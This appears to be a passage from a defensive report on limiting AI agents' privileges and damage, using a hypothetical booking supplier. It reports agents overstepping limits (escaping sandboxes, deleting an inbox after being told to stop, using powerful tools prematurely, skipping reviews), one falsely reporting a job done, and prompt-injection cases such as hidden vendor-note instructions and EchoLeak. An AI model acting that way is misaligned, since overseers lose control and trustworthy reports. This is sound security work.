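| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

To measure how much access each method removed, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Restricting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points. Adding RoBERTa-large, with slightly stricter settings than in the table, raised this to 84.4%. The combined system refused at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks.

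The 84.4% reduction includes necessary permissions that the system wrongly removed, and it is measured against an agent that started with all 15. Compared with an agent that already had only its department's permissions, the reduction was 78.3%. The result is still good, because tasks need some access and even a perfect system would have removed no more than about 86%. After the cuts, the average task held 4.85 points' worth of permissions, of which about 0.53 were unnecessary.

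The refusals are a bigger problem. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system would be ready for use if it refused necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten of the permissions it granted were necessary. No version met both conditions. RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 on its strictest setting but refused necessary permissions in 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku's refusals fell to 10% only when its precision dropped to 0.697.

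Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules made no difference while RoBERTa-large was working. With it switched off, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks they blocked, 56 would never have used both permissions. Noyan concludes that a system should apply such rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

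All the tasks were harmless, and the same six departments appeared in training and testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker or in a new department.

If 23% of the booking agent's 50,000 repairs a year lacked a necessary permission, staff would have to deal with about 32 a day. The supplier should be able to make that percentage much lower by using a fixed list of permissions for each type of fault, because the agent's tasks are so alike.

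### Checking each operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that checks the details OAuth usually leaves open, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. The agent sends this task to both banks. Each bank uses a language model to translate the task into a short program that describes the requests the bank should expect, and ordinary code then checks every request against that program. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. Unless the user approves, Chase refuses a payment of $101, or a payment of $100 to anyone else.

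Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, travel, shopping, office work and the chat service Slack, and on 634 requests that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 of these requests. It allowed 71 of the tasks as originally worded and referred the other 29 to the user, because they left something out or relied on instructions found elsewhere. After the researchers reworded those 29, PAuth allowed all 100.

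The translation costs an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. At 50,000 repairs a year, that is $100 to $1,900 annually for each server that does the translation.

The perfect score is limited evidence that PAuth resists attacks, because all 634 requests differed from a task that was already clear and genuine, and PAuth catches such differences by exact matching. PAuth depends on the user having read the task carefully and on the server's language model translating it correctly. In a harder test, an attacker could tamper with the task before anyone submitted it.

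*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require other companies to change their servers. Before deployment, it works out which tools an agent actually has and sorts them by risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and stay available. A tool that changes something becomes available only for a step that uses it, and a second language model checks each use against a summary of the task so far.

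AgenTRIM was tested on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with 629 prompt injection attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best-known type of attack succeeded 24.3% of the time without AgenTRIM and 2.4% with it. The agent also completed more of its tasks when nobody was attacking, 77.1% compared with 71.1%. But AgenTRIM made the agent take about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

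Most of the remaining successes came from one attack, which asked the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM left the necessary tool available because it only reads, and the attack worked about half the time. This would matter to the booking supplier, because reading dental patients' appointments can be harmful in itself. Betser and colleagues note that an organisation can class sensitive reading tools as high-risk, but they found that treating every tool this way made the agent considerably less useful.

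### Telling the agent what its tools cost

The methods above restrict what an agent can do. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether simply telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps. They used the ToolPrivBench tasks, in which ordinary and powerful tools can all do the job, but each ordinary tool fails the first time the agent tries it.

In some runs of the experiment, each tool's description had a label, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a personnel form or "administer, cost 9/10" for a tool that changes every company directory. Other runs had an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors, and some had both the labels and the instruction, or neither. Control runs had labels showing an irrelevant response time. Nothing prevented the agent from using a powerful tool in any of the runs.

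The table shows how often the five larger models completed a task without using a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

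On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and turned to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the retry succeeded.

The irrelevant labels did not reduce premature use of powerful tools on any model, so the information about privilege seems to have caused the improvement. On DeepSeek, the irrelevant labels raised premature use from 18.6% to 30.7% of tasks. A supplier that adds harmless-looking text to its tool descriptions should therefore retest the agent.

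Labels kept most of their effect on two smaller models when 30% of the costs were random. This helps a supplier that cannot label every tool perfectly, but it also means a model may follow a false label, so only the supplier should be able to edit the labels.

Labels and an instruction take very little effort and seem worth adding. They can't replace restrictions, because Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks when it had both, whereas it can't use a tool that the supplier has removed.

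A supplier that cannot remove every powerful tool at once could start with those that skip safety checks or give administrator authority. In the original experiments by Yang and colleagues, six of the eleven models used one of these two kinds most often. Nine were least likely to use tools that affected more people or systems than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, used a powerful tool in 45.7% of the tasks about skipping safety checks and 13.1% of those about affecting more people or systems than necessary.

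### Charging for access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues would go further and count any extra access against a limited budget. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner sets. Each loan expires after at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's power, which is 1 for reading, 3 for changing things and 9 for administering. An agent could therefore borrow permission to read for an hour but permission to change things for only 20 minutes.

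Some combinations are especially dangerous. An agent that reads untrusted text, can see sensitive data and can also send information out or change things could follow a planted instruction to leak that data. The proposal forbids any agent from having all three, and it makes access more expensive as an agent gets closer. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = total power borrowed ÷ (1 − f)

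Here f is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. An agent with two of the combination's three parts pays three times the basic price. Permission to read and change a project's code has a total power of 4, so borrowing it would cost that agent 12 units a minute.

In a simulation, an agent fixing a program borrowed permission to read the code, then borrowed permission to change it only after it found the fault. It held the second permission for 6 minutes, and the total cost was 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units. The simulation's settings were chosen to illustrate the idea, so these numbers aren't evidence that real agents would economise in this way.

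Under the ban on the combination, the booking supplier would have to divide the work between agents, because its current agent reads notes written by strangers, sees dental patients' appointments and triggers emails. Perhaps the agent that edits dental bookings would have no access to the notes.

### Vague tasks and planted requests

Any method that derives an agent's permissions from its task depends on how clearly someone has described the task. If a hotel writes "our June bookings look wrong, please sort them out", the supplier's system has to grant access to all the June bookings or ask what the hotel means. PAuth asks, which is safer, but people who have to answer many such questions tend to approve whatever they are shown. A form that makes the hotel pick a booking and a type of fault would avoid most of the questions.

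An attacker can also write a task designed to obtain excessive access. Noyan acknowledges that a program that chooses permissions by reading a task description will grant too much access if the description has been tampered with. The supplier can reduce this risk by taking the customer's identity from the login and the booking number from the form, and ignoring the free text when it sets permissions. It can also limit every token to one customer, regardless of the task.

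Someone could still submit hundreds of small requests that each look reasonable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the lack of limits on how such requests add up as one of the main gaps in current systems.

### Older systems

A hotel's customer-record system may offer only a single key that gives access to everything. A proxy can hold that key and pass on only the requests that match the task. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to open a firewall port in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's permissions can restrict the agent to one firewall and one type of change. If they cannot specify the port, the proxy checks it before passing on the request.

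The key inside the proxy still has all its permissions. Sharma and colleagues say that the security of a similar arrangement depends entirely on the proxy. The proxy also doesn't protect anything the agent can reach by another route. If a copy of the key is still in a file that the agent can read, as at PocketOS, the agent may find it and bypass the proxy. Parkinson and colleagues' own design requires every route to pass through the credential service, which they regard as its most demanding condition.

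Coarse permissions also limit how precisely a program can choose an agent's access. In Noyan's experiment, permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, partly because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan argues that a better model would not fix this and that companies should divide such permissions first. The booking supplier controls its own database, so it can start by creating a separate permission for each customer's bookings.

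### A new point of failure

An intruder who takes over the credential service or the proxy could gain access to all 200 customers, much as Klue's attacker did by changing the service that handled customers' tokens. The agent's shared account already had this weakness, but the authority is harder to misuse when it is held by a small program that reads no booking notes and follows no open-ended goal. Parkinson and colleagues add that such a program would be simple enough for mathematical tools to check that it always keeps to its limits.

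An outage is more likely than a break-in. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* describes a system that refuses a request if it gets no clear decision from the policy checker. If the booking supplier followed the same rule, repairs would stop whenever the credential service did. This is usually better than letting the agent continue unchecked, because staff can correct urgent bookings by hand. Engineers may be tempted to bring back the old shared account for a day, but temporary access often isn't removed. The supplier should delete that account once the new system works, and keep any emergency credential where the agent cannot read it.

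## How can the damage be limited once the agent is acting wrongly?

Even if each token covers only one repair, the booking agent can enter a wrong date at one hotel and repeat the mistake at the next with a new token. The supplier can't rule this out, but it can decide in advance how many customers such an error reaches, how much of it staff can undo and how quickly they can stop it.

### Separate storage for each customer

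Task-scoped credentials limit the agent to one customer's records at a time. If each customer also has its own database, a command that destroys a whole database destroys only one customer's data. Separate databases also let the supplier restore one hotel's data without touching that of the other 199.

Customers with separate databases usually still share something, such as the queue that sends emails, and a fault there can reach all of them.

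A barrier may also fail when it is needed. Microsoft 365 went down for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that safeguards between parts of the network should have contained the failure but did not. Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* makes clear that no AI agent or attacker caused the outage. Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The booking supplier can test its own barriers by using one hotel's token to request another hotel's booking and checking that the database rejects the request.

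### Sandboxes and outbound connections

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as a blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace. The month before, a government-backed assessment found 19 instances of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations across 10 test runs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The most serious was an unsuccessful supply-chain attack on an open-source software project.

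The NCSC wants agents to always run in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources they can contact. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the agency advises blocking all connections by default where possible and allowing only the necessary ones. If a list of allowed addresses is too coarse, a proxy can hold unusual connections until a person approves them. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from an agent that can contact anything to one that has no outside network access and uses a model that runs locally.

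Even with only the database and the model service on its list, the booking agent could still ruin bookings. It could also leak one guest's details by writing them into another guest's booking, which the booking software then emails out.

The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their sandboxes, as OpenAI's agents did to reach Hugging Face. It recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks, and keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible. This separation lets a supplier cut the agent off from its model even if the agent has taken control of the machine it runs on.

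### Limits on speed and volume

The booking agent handles 50,000 repairs a year, or about six an hour, so the supplier could cap it at 20 customers an hour without disrupting ordinary work.

Since the harm depends on the agent's speed and on how long it runs, whether the agent resumes after reaching its hourly cap matters more than the exact number. With a cap of 20 customers an hour, an error that starts at ten in the evening can reach 160 customers by six in the morning if the agent resumes each hour, but only 20 if the cap switches it off until someone has looked at its work.

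A cap on the agent's activity has to limit changed records as well as requests, because a single command can alter every booking in a database. It also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, because five copies each capped at 20 customers an hour could together reach 100 in that time.

Errors made at normal speed never trigger the cap. An agent that misreads dates while making its usual six repairs an hour would carry on until a check on the bookings or a customer complaint revealed the problem.

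### Delayed deletion and backups

A delay before deletion becomes final, like the 48 hours that Railway now allows, has to be longer than it takes people to notice the deletion. If the agent deletes a dental practice's appointments at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before the practice reopens.

The delay protects only against deletion. An agent that replaces a correct date with a wrong one has deleted nothing, so the supplier also needs to keep earlier versions of each record. The refund and email that follow a cancellation will go out at once unless the supplier delays them too. If the agent's credential allows it to shorten the delay, the delay offers no real protection.

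Backups can reverse much of the damage these measures don't prevent, provided the agent can't destroy them along with the data, as the PocketOS agent appeared to have done. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to the agent allow it to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten its retention period. The agent can still see when the last backup ran and whether a test restore worked.

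Jarmak suggests using the agent's own identity to attempt a forbidden change, checking that the system refuses it, and repeating the test whenever someone changes a role or permission. The test should include indirect routes, such as editing the policy that controls who can delete a backup. Even if a backup survives, it lacks any data customers entered after it was made.

### When human approval works

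Suppliers often require a person to approve actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This is meant to limit the number of requests, because people who see too many start approving them by reflex.

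Human approval may be a weak safeguard against an agent's dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But in Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

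A second AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 of them. Anthropic used the results to justify making that model the default reviewer for many of its customers, so the company had an interest in the comparison. The model missed 116 dangerous commands, so backups are still necessary.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a set-up script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

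*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

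Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
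| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of summarising the effect is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than the volunteers, who made only 12 decisions each and met an unsafe request every other time. A person who checked all of the booking agent's 50,000 repairs a year might see only about five harmful ones. At 33 seconds per repair, checking them would take about 460 hours a year, nearly all of it spent approving correct repairs.

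However, asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the overreach that got through did so because they approved it when asked. A supplier that already knows its agent should never do something is better off blocking it than asking users to approve it.

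*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests because they are tired or need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust it more. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. A refusal therefore has to block the outcome, whatever route the agent takes. If the booking supplier's staff refuse a refund, the payment service should also reject a refund that the agent triggers by cancelling the booking.

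Jarmak recommends asking for approval of whole operational decisions instead of many small steps. Hyrax's figures fit this advice, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only about 3% of individual prompts. However, many of the plan rejections may concern the plan's quality rather than its safety.

For the booking supplier, a useful approval request might read: "Cancel 12 duplicate bookings at this hotel, refund £1,840 and email 12 guests. Nobody can recall the emails." It should list the bookings and show why the agent flagged them as duplicates. The software should wait for approval, however long that takes, and then carry out only those 12 cancellations. The agent has to ask again before cancelling any other booking.

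### How to shut the agent down

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may require more than stopping the AI process, and that the organisation should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its communication with the model.

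Suppose the booking agent has wrongly cancelled 60 hotel bookings by the time someone notices. The payment service has paid 15 refunds, and the other 45 are waiting in a queue. If the supplier stops only the model, the booking software will still pay all 45 and email the guests that they have no room. A full shutdown has four steps:

1. **Stop the process.** The operator shuts down the harness and blocks its connection to the model, so the agent can't choose any new actions. Many systems restart an unfinished job automatically when the program running it dies. The operator therefore has to cancel the job as well, or a new copy of the agent may pick it up.
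2. **Revoke the tokens.** A copy of the agent that has lost contact with the supplier's control system may still be running and making changes. Revoking its tokens makes other systems reject its requests. The credential service also has to stop issuing new ones.
3. **Stop sub-agents and queued jobs.** A sub-agent may run as a separate program with its own token, so it can survive the first two steps. The operator should freeze the queue of refunds and emails without emptying it, because it also contains legitimate payments and shows what the agent set in motion.
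4. **Cut the integrations.** The supplier disconnects the affected customers' payment, email and customer-record services. This keeps wrong records from spreading, but it also stops the hotels from taking deposits, which is a reason to leave it until last.

This order suits an agent that is making mistakes in the supplier's own database. If money is leaving customers' accounts, or an intruder has copied the stored tokens, the supplier should cut the integrations first and accept the interruption. Whatever the order, requests already sent may still take effect. Jarmak describes a partial remedy, in which each new holder of a job gets a higher number and the receiving system rejects changes that carry an old one. This stops a delayed request from a replaced copy of the agent, but only at services that check the number.

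The off switch also has to work during the failure. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* points out that one login service may control the agent, the override and the backup application, so that a single outage disables all three. Somebody also has to be there to use the switch. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and running experiments in office hours before allowing work at night or at weekends. It also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy to identify, which would help an outside organisation work out whom to call.

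### Finding out what the agent finished

A sudden stop leaves it unclear whether some actions went through. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The medical supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, whose records still list the order as "awaiting confirmation". If the agent tries again when the connection returns, the hospital gets two shipments. Dropping the task would leave the hospital with no shipment if the first order had not gone through.

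Jarmak reproduced this problem by stopping a program after it had sent another service a request to merge a code change but before it had recorded the result. When restarted, the program sent the request again and reported success. A second version recorded the planned request before sending it. After the same interruption, it found the record with no result, did not resend the request, and asked a person to check. It marked the job as failed, which was less convenient but avoided reporting a success it had not confirmed.

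A common protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time a program repeats a request. If the payment service has already paid a refund with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The key has to identify the particular refund. If each attempt had a new key, the service would treat two attempts as separate refunds and pay both. A key that named only the guest might block a legitimate refund for the guest's next booking. Some services don't accept idempotency keys, and others store them only for a limited time.

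When the outcome is unclear, each hotel should therefore check the payment service's own records before anyone retries. The agent's account of what it did is less reliable. Jarmak cites a practitioner whose restarted agent found a nearly complete task list, ticked off the remaining steps and reported the job done, although neither it nor the agent before it had changed anything.

Correcting copied records also takes some care, because staff may have edited them since. Suppose the agent moved 300 dental patients' appointments, and receptionists have already agreed new times by phone with 40 of those patients. To correct the records safely, the supplier first pauses synchronisation, then changes only the appointments that still have the wrong date the agent entered. That repairs 260 and leaves 40 for the practice to check. The supplier should make the same comparison in the practice's customer-record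 system before turning synchronisation back on.

### Reopening in stages

The Microsoft 365 outage shows why a supplier should not turn everything back on at once. As servers returned, waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers worked through the servers in groups, taking each one out of service, restarting it, installing a fix, restarting it again and putting it back into use. Microsoft restored traffic gradually. Even then, a surge of requests after the outage overloaded a service for managing Teams meeting-room devices, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*.

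Microsoft could establish that its servers worked, but its customers had to make their own checks. For example, only Hamilton's city council in New Zealand could establish which payments and applications to the council had gone through. The council kept its online services closed through the weekend, although residents could still pay bills in person on the Friday. It reopened the services one at a time after checking them, and all were running by Monday afternoon, Eurasia Review reports.

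The Microsoft 365 outage delayed many business emails, but none were permanently lost. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) warns that businesses could create duplicate requests if they restart automated work without checking its status. AI agents could easily have done the same, since the outage also disrupted the connections that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use to reach Microsoft 365.

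The booking supplier could restart its agent with permission only to read bookings and suggest repairs, and have staff compare those suggestions with the correct answers. It could then let the agent make changes for one hotel, then for a group of 20 customers, and reconnect refunds and emails last. Each customer should be able to keep its own integrations closed until it has finished checking.

A careful restart will catch a fault that appears quickly, but may miss one that depends on rare conditions. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the defect behind Microsoft's outage had passed a gradual release over several weeks and then caused no trouble for more than three months. The supplier should therefore keep the speed cap and the separate backups after the agent returns to full service.

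## Who must do what, and who answers for the harm?

Up to four organisations have some control over the booking agent: the company that trained its model, the supplier that runs it, the company that hosts it, and the customer whose bookings it changes. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work of managing an agent among several of these parties.

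### Dividing the work

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the developer, who builds an agent, from the deployer, who uses it. A supplier that builds its own agent is both, while one that buys a finished agent is only the deployer.

| Party | Duties in the guidance | For the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model against attacks before release, and announce material changes to it | Tell the supplier about a new version, so it can retest the agent |
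| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task, check access to tools before use, and limit the rate of calls | Issue a token for one booking |
| Deployer | Adapt the limits to the setting, decide which actions need new authorisation, and keep the agent from having too much access to its host machine | Require approval for refunds |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access | Offer a server that can contact only approved addresses |

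The model developer's duties in the table come from the guidance's sections on identity and attacks. The guidance gives the developer no duties on least privilege, which makes sense because the developer cannot see the supplier's database or decide who may change it. But the supplier chooses the model, and models differ greatly in how readily they use a powerful tool after an error.

The guidance on least privilege also does not cover the supplier's customers. The omission is understandable because the guidance is about building and running agents, but the hotels and dental practices issue some of the credentials the booking agent can use.

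### What only the customer can do

A hotel cannot restrict the agent's service account, but it can restrict the keys and tokens it gives the supplier for its payment, email and customer-record services. For example, if its payment service allows it, the hotel can issue a key that permits no more than £500 of refunds a day. That limit holds even if the supplier has set up its agent badly.

Some services can also restrict a credential to the supplier's usual internet addresses. Klue's attacker sent requests from new addresses, so this restriction would probably have blocked them. It would not block requests from the supplier's own agent or from an intruder working inside the supplier's servers.

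The hotel should keep its own log of how each credential is used, because an intruder at the supplier may delete the supplier's records. It also needs to keep the log for longer than a warning might take to arrive. In the Australian Medicare case, the warning took almost three months.

Only the hotel, or the service that issued the token, can revoke it without the supplier's help. The hotel should find out in advance which screen to use and who has permission, then try revoking the token at a quiet time to see what stops working. Cancelling a subscription may not end the supplier's access, as the Context.ai case showed.

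A customer can automate some of this. In SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, Deb Banerjee recommends "circuit breakers" that revoke an agent's tokens as soon as it behaves very abnormally. A hotel, for example, could automatically suspend the payment key after ten refunds in an hour. Banerjee, whose company Anvilogic works in security, would also have defensive AI agents watch the suppliers' agents. Large companies may find that useful, but an agent that reads logs from many systems and can cut connections also has privileged access, so somebody has to set its scope too.

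These measures don't protect the bookings, which are in the supplier's database. To protect them, the hotel can only send the supplier less data and keep its own copy.

### Questions to ask before connecting

The table lists five questions about the booking supplier's original arrangement, the answers the supplier would have to give, and the answers a customer should hope to hear.

| Question | Original arrangement | Better answer |
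|---|---|---|
| What can the agent change? | Any booking, the backups, and whatever your stored tokens allow | One field of one booking at a time |
| Does one credential cover several customers? | Yes, all 200 | No, and we regularly test that one customer's token cannot open another's records |
| How do you stop it? | An engineer shuts down the server | A named person can stop it at any hour, and you can pause it for your own account |
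| What do you log? | The change and the name of a shared account | The change, the task behind it and who asked for it, in a log you can download |
| When will you tell us about a problem? | When we have finished investigating | Within 24 hours of suspecting that it affects you, even if we don't know the cause |

An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests similar questions and adds one about how the supplier prevents prompt injection and misuse. Almost any supplier can describe its precautions, so the customer would learn more by asking for test results, such as what the agent did when the supplier planted instructions in a booking's notes field.

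### Why questionnaires and certificates miss these points

Large customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the supplier's controls, or an ISO 27001 certificate, which shows that the supplier has a system for managing security risks. In Britain they may also ask for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme based on five basic controls. The booking supplier could plausibly obtain all three while its agent used one account for all 200 customers. These schemes assess how a company manages security in general, and none is designed to measure how many customers one credential can affect.

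Beacon, which sells customer-record software to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, was certified to ISO 27001 and the stricter version of Cyber Essentials. According to *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, somebody used compromised credentials to enter Beacon's systems and probably downloaded all its customers' data from the backups. The data was encrypted, but the intruder may have been able to decrypt it. Beacon told customers to assume that the intruder had downloaded everything they stored with Beacon.

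A charity could not have learned from the certificates that a single intrusion might expose its data along with every other customer's. No agent was involved in this breach, and one breach doesn't show that certificates are useless. Certified companies may well suffer fewer break-ins than others.

Supplier checks can also be too infrequent. Miller says in *Cyber security* that most businesses check their suppliers with a questionnaire once a year. A supplier could answer truthfully in January and start using an agent in February. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors its own agents and found them skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code, often 50 to 100 steps into a task, which a yearly questionnaire would probably miss.

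Some customers request a list of a product's software components, but they can learn little about an agent's behaviour from even an up-to-date list, because that behaviour depends on what the agent reads. Banerjee gives the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security documented in June 2025. A single incoming email could make Copilot send confidential files to an attacker without the user doing anything.

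### Grading agents by autonomy

The article in Infosecurity Magazine proposes that customers sort suppliers' agents into three tiers. Tier A agents can only read, Tier B agents suggest actions for a person to approve, and Tier C agents make changes themselves. Tier C agents would need narrow service accounts, tamper-evident logs, a kill switch and a way to undo their changes.

The tiers are simple enough for a small business to use and would help a customer decide how closely to examine an agent, but they are a poor measure of the harm it can do. The article calls Tier A agents secure for monitoring, reporting and analysis, but an agent that can read every dental patient's appointments could leak them all. Tier B depends on people to approve the agent's suggestions, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

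A Tier C agent that can change one date in one booking is probably safer than a Tier A agent that can read the records of all 200 customers. A better grading would combine the agent's autonomy, the number of customers one credential can reach, and how much of the damage is reversible. The customer would also have to regrade the agent whenever it changed, since a supplier may be able to turn a Tier B agent into a Tier C one by switching off an approval step.

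### Contract terms

A contract can require the supplier to keep the agent within the limits it described before the customer connected. Six terms matter most.

The contract should state specifically what the agent may use each connection for, because a purpose such as "to provide the service" would allow almost anything. If the agent may use a connection only "to take deposits, and to refund them when the hotel cancels a booking", a refund that it started by itself would be a breach of contract.

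The supplier should tell customers before it introduces an agent, gives it new permissions or removes an approval step. Thirty days' notice would give a hotel time to object or narrow the access its tokens grant. The supplier should not have to give notice before urgently reducing an agent's access.

A right to audit the supplier is of little use to a driving school with no security staff, and the supplier could not easily host 200 audits. The customers would benefit more from one independent test of whether the agent can move from one customer's records to another's, with the results available to all of them.

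**Incident notice.** Many contracts require notice of a "security breach" or "unauthorised access". A supplier could argue that neither term covers an agent that deleted bookings with a valid credential, so the contract should also require notice of harmful errors. It should require the supplier to say which customers and tokens are affected, which Klue's first general alert did not do. The two sides also need to agree on how to send and verify warnings, because a genuine one can look like fraud. Exclaimer, an email company, found that 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

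**Liability caps.** Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a hotel pays £250 a month, so the cap is £3,000. If a failure costs the hotel £15,000, it bears the other £12,000 itself.

Removing the cap may not help if the failure reaches all 200 customers. They would lose £3 million in total, but the supplier's income from them is only £600,000 a year. The supplier would probably go bankrupt before paying most of the claims.

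If the supplier's insurance paid up to £1 million per event, each of the 200 customers would get £5,000, a third of its loss. If the failure harmed only one hotel, the same policy could pay its full £15,000 loss. Separate credentials may therefore be worth more to a customer than a higher cap.

The customer should ask whether the insurance policy covers an agent's mistake. A policy that pays only after unauthorised access may not cover a deletion by an agent with a valid key. Some policies may exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

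### The rules that already apply

Data protection law gives the booking supplier's customers some rights whatever their contracts say. The other two sets of rules probably don't apply to this supplier.

| Rules | Do they cover an agent's error? | Do they cover an attack? | Do they apply to the booking supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK GDPR | Yes, if a breach of security harms personal data | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
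| DORA (EU) | Yes, if it compromises a financial firm's systems | Yes | No, unless it sells to financial firms |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Apparently, if the impact is significant | Yes, if the impact is or could be significant | Probably not, and it is not yet law |

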